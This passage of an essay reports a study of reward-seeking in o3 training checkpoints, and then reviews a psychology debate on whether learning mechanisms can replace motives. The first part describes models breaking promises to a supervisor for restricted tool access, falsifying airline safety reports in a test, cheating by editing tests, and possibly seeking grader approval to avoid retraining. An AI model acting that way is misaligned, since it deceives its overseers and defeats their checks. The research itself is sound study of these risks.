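Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law against each other in pairs. The features were matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, so the model had little other reason to prefer one option over the other. Each version needed 36 separately trained copies, one for each combination of three features,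 six pairs and two directions.

Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's lead over each of its three opponents grew during training. The estimated probability of an increase rounded to 1.000 in each case. The gaps between the opponents changed much less, so the model had not just become more responsive to anyone its documents described. The grader's lead clearly grew on short Python tasks, but its lead over users probably shrank on a test that combined coding with ethical dilemmas.

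The team then tested behavior more serious than the use of quotation marks. In one test, the model needs a restricted tool to finish a coding task, but can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
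|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise at a rate close to this 87% before it read any of the documents, so its dishonesty was not new. The experiment showed that a belief about the grader could nearly eliminate that dishonesty, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. In one transcript from the other copy, the model recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, and made the promise, then broke it. A second test, in which the model could falsify safety reports for an airline, also produced a small gap early in training and a large one late.

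### Whether the gap measures a motive

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues needed models whose leanings they already knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please each of the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the party it had been trained to please. On three other tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method, because the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role least well.

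They may be right, but treating what a model was trained to do as the truth about what it wants is risky, since that assumption is in doubt. They did reduce the risk by checking the models' preferences separately, with direct questions and new tasks.

A more independent check came from two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with a flawed reward. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, up from 33 in the original, but rose only from 2 to 15 in the one based on Kimi K2.5. Redwood already had the impression that the first model had taken to cheating more strongly. The fake documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that these models had learned a general tendency to please graders as well as the specific habit of editing tests.

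Some other explanations for the rise in o3 are harder to exclude. The late version mentioned the fake documents more often in its reasoning, so it may have remembered them better. When the researchers counted only answers in which the model recalled the preferences correctly, the gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997. But this left very few of the early version's answers, at most 1.1% on each of ten tests. The researchers also considered whether a better programmer might find graders more relevant to code than users are. They suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but have not yet done so.

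All the evidence about how the gap changes comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks. A later model might notice that the documents were fake. If the gap were zero, it would be hard to know whether the model didn't care about the grader or the documents hadn't worked. The results also don't show how o3 behaved after safety training, which these versions had not received.

### Testing for a motive without assuming it

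Even with these limits, the study makes it hard to argue that the training reward determines a system's motives. It also doesn't show that trained systems never aim at anything like reward. The late version of o3 seems to have done so in some situations, and much more than the early version did.

The method also doesn't assume that the model aims for reward. Its formula treats the grader as one candidate among several, and works just as well for comparing users with leadership. This fits the theory that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. The researchers change the model's belief, keep the rest of the model as similar as they can, and see whether its action changes too. This is a practical version of the experiments that narrow down a reward function by changing an agent's environment, except that the researchers change the agent's beliefs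 about its environment. On Schroeder's theory, a copy that has stopped learning from reward would not want anything, but that distinction would matter little to someone deciding whether to trust the model's promises.

The researchers still have to choose the candidates, just as MacDermott and colleagues had to choose which variables a utility function could include. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that something they didn't test, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might have influenced o3 more than the grader did.

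The gap also doesn't distinguish terminal from instrumental reward-seeking. One model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, while another seeks approval so that its developers won't retrain it and change its other goals. Both would follow the grader in every test described here. One could try to tell them apart by teaching the model either that the grader's scores will affect its future training or that nobody will ever use them. A model that valued approval for its own sake should follow the grader in both cases, while one that was protecting another goal should follow it only when it believes the scores will affect its training.

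## Whether a learning mechanism can explain a particular motive

The training run behind o3 used reinforcement learning throughout, yet the model's tendency to follow its grader grew a great deal during the run, so knowing how the model learned was not enough to identify its motives. Psychologists have been debating a similar question about people, namely whether we would still need to mention what a person wants if we knew exactly how she learns and decides.

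In *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, Murayama and Jach (2025) argue that psychologists rely too heavily on motives and should study the processes that produce motivated behaviour. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 25 commentaries on the article and a response from Murayama and Jach. Many commentators agreed that these processes deserve more study, but several doubted that a mechanism could replace a motive.

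### The black-box problem

Murayama and Jach mainly target motives that psychologists use to explain a wide range of complicated behaviour, such as the need to belong, rather than hunger and thirst. Their main example is the need for competence, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan defined in 1985 as a motivation to experience mastery and success. Psychologists cite it to explain why monkeys solve puzzles, why people study one subject for years and why we look for positive feedback.

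This kind of explanation treats the need as a black box, because it doesn't say what the need is or how it produces behaviour. Shenhav's "homungoalus" problem is much the same, since whatever starts the behaviour also needs an explanation. Murayama and Jach think the main danger is that the explanation sounds complete, so researchers stop looking further.

They object that inferring a need for competence from monkeys' puzzle-solving doesn't explain the need itself. They don't accuse psychologists of arguing in a circle. Someone who infers the need can use it to predict that monkeys will explore a new cage, so the need is more than a new name for the puzzle-solving.

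The black box also makes motives hard to define. Suppose researchers want to know whether satisfying students' need for competence improves their mathematics results. They would normally compare students with equal self-esteem, to avoid mistaking the effects of self-esteem for those of competence. But if self-esteem is part of the need for competence, the comparison removes some of what they are trying to measure. Psychologists have no agreed way to decide whether it is part of the need, because they define the need by the behaviour it is meant to explain.

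### How a knowledge gap becomes a reward

Murayama and Jach's alternative draws on Murayama's 2022 model, in which information is itself a reward. Suppose a walker sees a heron and realises that she doesn't know where herons nest. This is a knowledge gap. She estimates, usually unconsciously, how rewarding the answer would be, and looks it up if the estimate is high enough. Getting the answer feels good, which raises the value she expects from similar information in future. The answer also adds to what she already knows and makes her aware of new gaps, such as why herons nest in groups, and the cycle begins again.

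An agent that works this way keeps looking for things it doesn't know. No part of the model represents mastery or competence, though an observer would naturally say that the agent wants to master its surroundings. Murayama and Jach conclude that the need for competence is an emergent property of such processes, and a label that people apply to patterns in their own behaviour and feelings. They cite a similar result from 1996, in which Thomas Shultz and Mark Lepper reproduced experiments on cognitive dissonance with a simulated network. Psychologists usually explain those experiments by a motive to keep one's beliefs consistent, but the network had no such motive.

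In *Almost, but not quite there*, Gernigon and colleagues object that the curious agent's persistence isn't strictly emergent, since anyone can predict it by following the cycle step by step. They may be right that the word doesn't strictly apply, but the agent still acts as though it wanted mastery, although nothing in it represents that desire.

The model also explains exploration and lasting interest separately, whereas the need for competence is meant to explain both. In the model, the agent explores because information is rewarding, but it sticks with a subject for years because each answer raises new questions. The model therefore predicts that an agent that quickly forgot its answers would still explore but never develop a lasting interest. This prediction does not follow from attributing both behaviours to a single need.

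### What a shared mechanism leaves out

The walker now spends her weekends watching herons. Her neighbour, who learns in exactly the same way, spends his watching trains. There is a simple argument that the learning mechanism can't explain the difference:

1. Two agents can share a learning mechanism and have different motives.
2. Something that two agents share can't by itself explain a difference between them.
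3. So the mechanism can't by itself explain why one agent has this motive and another has that one.
4. What differs between the two agents is the content of their rewards, meaning which things reward them and how much.
5. So to explain a particular motive, we need an account of that content.

The two animals in the maze establish the first step, since they had the same learning rule but sought different foods. The second step, that a shared factor can't explain a difference, is hard to deny. If two houses both contain air and only one burns down, the air doesn't explain why only that one burned, even though the fire needed air.

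The difference in rewards, (10, 0) for one animal and (0, 10) for the other, explains their different choices even if we count the rewards as part of the mechanism. Counting them this way would give the animals different mechanisms, and so would give a reason to reject the third step, but it wouldn't tell us anything new about why one of them seeks cheese.

The fourth step is too strong. Suppose both neighbours find every answer equally rewarding, and each answer raises two new questions on the same subject. She began with one question about a heron, and he began with one about a passing train. After ten answers, each has eleven open questions, hers all about herons and his all about trains. Their reward functions are the same, and their questions differ because of what each happened to see first. Gershman's agents can diverge for a similar reason.

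The argument therefore supports the broader conclusion that explaining a particular motive requires knowing something about the agent besides how it learns, such as what rewards it or what has happened to it. Given that information, the learning mechanism can explain much of the motive. For example, it explains how a single glimpse of a heron led to a lifelong interest, which the glimpse alone could not. It provides no comparable explanation for an animal whose rewards were (10, 0) from the start.

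Murayama and Jach see part of this difficulty. Their processes take place within one person from moment to moment, and they say it isn't obvious how such processes could account for stable differences between people. Heckhausen and Rheinberg, in *Don't throw motivation out with the black box*, complain that the article neglects these differences, and recall an older theory that included them. In the model that John Atkinson published in 1957, the pull of a task is

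(S − F) × p(1 − p)

where p is the chance of success, S is the strength of a person's motive to succeed and F is the strength of the motive to avoid failure. Imagine two people choosing between a puzzle they have an even chance of solving and one they have a 90% chance of solving. The last part of the formula is 0.25 for the first puzzle and 0.09 for the second. If S − F is 1, the harder puzzle has the stronger pull. If S − F is −1, the pulls are −0.25 and −0.09, so the person prefers the easier one.

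Both people follow the same formula, which makes testable predictions about their choices. Because S and F are themselves motives, the formula explains how hope and fear lead someone to pick a puzzle but not why one person is hopeful and another fearful. Heckhausen and Rheinberg look for the explanation in childhood, especially in how children's feelings change as they pursue goals with their parents.

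### What makes information rewarding

André and Baumeister, in *Motivation needs cognition but is not just about cognition*, say that a reward is rewarding because somebody wants or likes it. The same thing can delight one person and leave another indifferent, so its appeal must depend on the person as well as the thing. They add that information isn't rewarding to a computer, because computers have no motivation. That claim is doubtful as stated, since engineers have built robots that seek information. But the robots' designers had to decide that information would count as a reward, which supports the underlying point.

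A knowledge gap is also not enough to make anyone curious. André and Baumeister point out that we know we don't know the phone numbers of distant strangers or the middle names of thousands of dead people, but don't want to find out.

Murayama and Jach acknowledge that their model doesn't specify which information is rewarding, and mention three candidates from other research. One is novelty. Another is entropy, which measures how uncertain the agent is before it gets the answer. The third is Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can measure how much the answer changes the agent's beliefs.

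Suppose a curious agent can watch a screen of random static with 100 black or white dots, look up a stranger's seven-digit phone number, or find out which of eight familiar birds built a nest. In each case, all the possibilities are equally likely, and the agent already knows that the static is random. In the table, novelty is 1 for anything the agent has not come across before, and the other two measures are in bits.

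| What counts as reward | Next frame of static | Stranger's phone number | Which bird built the nest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncertainty beforehand | 100 | 23.3 | 3 |
| Change in beliefs about lasting facts | 0 | 23.3 | 3 |

Rewarding novelty or uncertainty would keep the agent watching static forever, because every frame is new and unpredictable. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. The third measure avoids it, but all three make the phone number more rewarding than the nest. With uncertainty or the third measure, the agent becomes a birdwatcher only if we make each bit of information about birds about eight times as rewarding as a bit about phone numbers.

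That extra weight is an assumption about what the agent cares about. Murayama and Jach themselves warn against explaining a behaviour by adding a bonus to its value, since this doesn't explain where the behaviour comes from.

The weight might have a further explanation. An answer about birds raises new questions and a phone number doesn't, so an agent that looked ahead would have a reason to prefer the nest. Or the agent may want the information for some other purpose, as a farmer might want to know which birds eat seeds. The value of knowing about birds then comes from the value of the crop, which needs its own explanation.

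In *Beyond reductionism*, Sheldon and Ryan raise the problem earlier in the cycle. They argue that being aware of a knowledge gap already implies some desire to know, since a person without that desire would neither perceive the gap nor care about it. This conflates perceiving a gap with caring about it. A robot can register that part of its map is blank without being motivated to fill it in. But they are right that something has to make the blank a reason to explore, and in the model only the reward for information does this.

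Among the other commentators, Ainslie suggests that the model leaves out appetites for endogenous reward, while van Lieshout and colleagues, in *Predictive processing*, suggest that it leaves out prior preferences that reflect what kind of person someone takes herself to be. Either could explain why one student reads an article closely while another skims it and goes to cook dinner for friends. We would still need to know why the students differ in their appetites or in how they see themselves.

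### How far the assumption can be removed

Murayama and Jach accept that their model isn't free of motives. It assumes that people look for information they expect to be highly rewarding, which one could call a motivation. They think nobody could remove such assumptions without understanding the basic biological or physical mechanisms that produce behaviour.

One proposal is to break motives into narrower ones. A reward for information replaces the need for competence, and a reward for novelty or for changes in belief may replace that in turn. Eventually what remains seems too small to call a motive. For example, many researchers would see no use in saying that we are motivated to turn and look at an object that suddenly appears.

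This makes their position easier to defend but weakens the original complaint. Schuetze and Rutten, in *Adopt process-oriented models (if they're more useful)*, say that the model replaces one black box with another. It assumes a reward for knowledge where psychologists assumed a need for competence, and one can ask where either comes from. Schuetze and Rutten would choose whichever is more useful. A driver doesn't need to know how an engine works, but a mechanic does. Similarly, teachers may get more help from an idea like self-efficacy (a person's belief in their own ability) than from a computational model.

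Ozgan and Allen, in *Motivational whack-a-mole*, go further and argue that the most basic parts of an explanation of motivation can never themselves be explained. They think Murayama and Jach explain behaviour by how certain basic parts are arranged, but have to take the parts as given.

A more specific account of a motive can still be an improvement. Almost any kind of exploration fits the need for competence, whereas the three measures in the table make different predictions about static, so an experiment could rule some of them out. If researchers found that an agent ignored static and sought changes in its beliefs, they would learn something new about its motives, but it would still be a fact about what rewards the agent. Breaking the motive down describes its content more exactly, and we still need that description to predict what the agent will do.

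Ozgan and Allen's own solution is to drop the idea that something has to start behaviour. Living things are always active, so a motive only selects among what an organism might do next. If they are right, we don't need a special explanation of why the walker gets up at all, but we still need to explain why she goes to the lake rather than the station.

Murayama and Jach say less about this second matter. Psychologists traditionally hold that motivation both energises and directs behaviour. Murayama and Jach criticise motives mainly as energisers, and accept that their criticism doesn't directly apply to the directing role. Hunger, for instance, directs an animal by changing how much food is worth to it. Custers and colleagues write in *The unboxing has already begun* that incentive theorists have treated needs in general this way since the 1970s.

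The source question is largely about direction, such as why one animal runs to the cheese while an equally energetic one runs to the grapes. Murayama and Jach think that theories of goals and values would also benefit from a mechanism. Existing theories list factors that influence which goals people adopt, such as beliefs and feelings, without specifying how these lead to a decision.

In *Postcard from inside the black box*, Spurrett suggests a test for any proposed motive. All of a person's motives share one body, and the walker can't go to the lake and to lunch at once, so a theory of curiosity should include how curiosity competes with hunger or tiredness. Researchers study such competition by measuring how much of one reward people will give up for another, such as how much money they will pay for a drink. The knowledge-gap model can't predict when the walker will leave the lake for lunch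 until we know how much she values an answer compared with a sandwich.

### Operations without content

Moors (2025), in *When unpacking the black box of motivation invites three forms of reductionism*, thinks Murayama and Jach's approach tends towards explanations without content. A standard mechanism in psychology consists of representations, which have content such as "cheese on the left", and operations that act on them, such as comparing two values. Moors suspects that the ideal is to keep only the operations, and warns that the explanation could then lose much of its power.

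If we describe the walker only by how she learns, she detects a gap, estimates a value, acts on the highest estimate and revises it afterwards. The same description fits her neighbour on the station platform, so we cannot use it to predict where she will be on Saturday unless we add that her gaps concern herons.

Murayama and Jach might not go this far. Their agent has knowledge, questions and expectations, all of which are about something. Still, a mechanism that fits every curious agent can seem to explain each one more deeply, even though it fits them all because it leaves out how they differ.

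Moors also points out that psychologists already distinguish two kinds of theory. Process theories describe how goals lead to behaviour, while content theories list people's fundamental goals, such as autonomy, competence and connectedness. The need for competence belongs to a content theory, but the model Murayama and Jach offer in its place is a process theory. If competence is a poor choice of goal, Moors would look for a better one, or treat competence as a goal of achieving one's other goals.

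### Whether motives are real causes

Murayama and Jach also argue that underlying processes, rather than high-level motives, cause behaviour. Scarantino (2025), in *Motivational constructs*, replies that motives are causes too. On the account of causation that the article seems to accept, A causes B if intervening on A is an effective way to change B. Making people thirsty makes them drink more, and changing their need for competence changes how much they explore, even if that need works by making information rewarding.

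Scarantino adds that the opposite view would rule out too many causes. If a motive stops being a cause once we find the computation behind it, then the computation should stop being a cause once we find the physical processes behind that. By the same reasoning, only subatomic processes might be left as causes.

This seems right about the curious agent. If an engineer sets a robot's reward for information to zero and the robot stops exploring, someone who says it has lost its curiosity has identified a real cause, only in less detail. With people, it is harder to know what we have changed. Praising a student might affect her need for competance, her self-esteem or her expectation that the next lesson will be interesting, and researchers don't agree on how to distinguish these.

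Scarantino also worries that the concept of a need for competence covers too much. Psychologists use it to explain how a student explores possible degree subjects and how a rat explores a maze, although these probably involve quite different processes. A scientific concept should group things that behave alike. Chemists can generalise usefully about water but not about air, because air is too mixed.

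In *Higher-order motivational constructs as personal-level fictions*, Jurjako suggests treating motives such as the need for competence as useful fictions, like the equator or the average person. Jurjako notes that Murayama and Jach give two incompatible descriptions of this need, as an emergent property, which would be real, and as an interpretation that people place on their own behaviour, which may be false.

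Jurjako also thinks the black-box problem confuses two kinds of explanation. When the walker says she went to the lake to see the herons, she gives her reason, and this may be a complete account of her reasons. Someone who asks what went on in her brain is asking for a different explanation, not a missing part of hers. This is a good defence of everyday explanations, but it doesn't explain why she wants to see herons when her neighbour doesn't.

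A motive can be explained even if it is itself a cause. Thirst makes an animal drink, and a physiologist can explain the thirst by a loss of water. Scarantino can therefore be right that motives cause behaviour, while Murayama and Jach are right that psychologists shouldn't stop when they have found a motive.

### Three questions about one curious agent

Some of the disagreement comes from mixing up three questions: how a motive operates, how a particular agent came to have it, and why such motives arose. Murayama and Jach separate some of these when they say that evolution may explain why people have a motive, but not what the motive is or how it works. Sheldon and Ryan reply that computations are part of the "how" of motivation and not the "why". But Murayama and Jach use "why" to refer to what a motive did for our ancestors, while Sheldon and Ryan use it to refer to what moves a person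 now, such as the goal of becoming a researcher.

| Question about the walker | Short answer | What the learning mechanism contributes |
|---|---|---|
| How does her curiosity operate? | She notices a gap, expects the answer to be rewarding and looks for it | Most of the answer |
| How did she become curious about herons? | She happened to see one, and each answer raised new questions | It explains how the sighting led to a lasting interest, but takes the sighting and the reward for information as given |
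| Why are there curious animals at all? | Exploring helped their ancestors survive and breed | Very little |

Murayama and Jach have a much better explanation of how curiosity operates. Their model predicts that the walker will have new questions after she learns where herons nest, whereas we can predict almost nothing about what she will do then from the claim that she has a need for competence.

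How she became curious about herons depends partly on her past. Given a reward function and a record of what she had seen and read, we could use the model to work out how her interest grew. If she were a robot, we could ask her designers why information rewards her at all, but since she is a person, we have to ask why curious animals exist.

Bunzeck and Haesler, in *Exploring novelty to unpack the black-box of motivation*, suggest that exploring helped animals learn which foods were nutritious and which snakes were dangerous. The simulated bird that did best with a large reward for novelty illustrates how selection could produce a motive to explore. Neither explains curiosity about herons in particular, since an ancestor who was curious about some other bird might have done just as well.

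In *Human motivation is organized hierarchically, from proximal (means) to ultimate (ends)*, Dubourg, Chambon and Baumard think that evolution gave people a limited number of ends and left them free to invent the means. They use their own commentary as an example, which they might have written to appear competent, to learn something new, or to give something back for the salaries they receive as public employees. All three motives could plausibly have evolved, so we can't tell from evolutionary theory which one they had. We also can't tell from a learning mechanism that could have produced the same commentary from any of the three. We would have to find out more about them, such as whether they would have written it anonymously.
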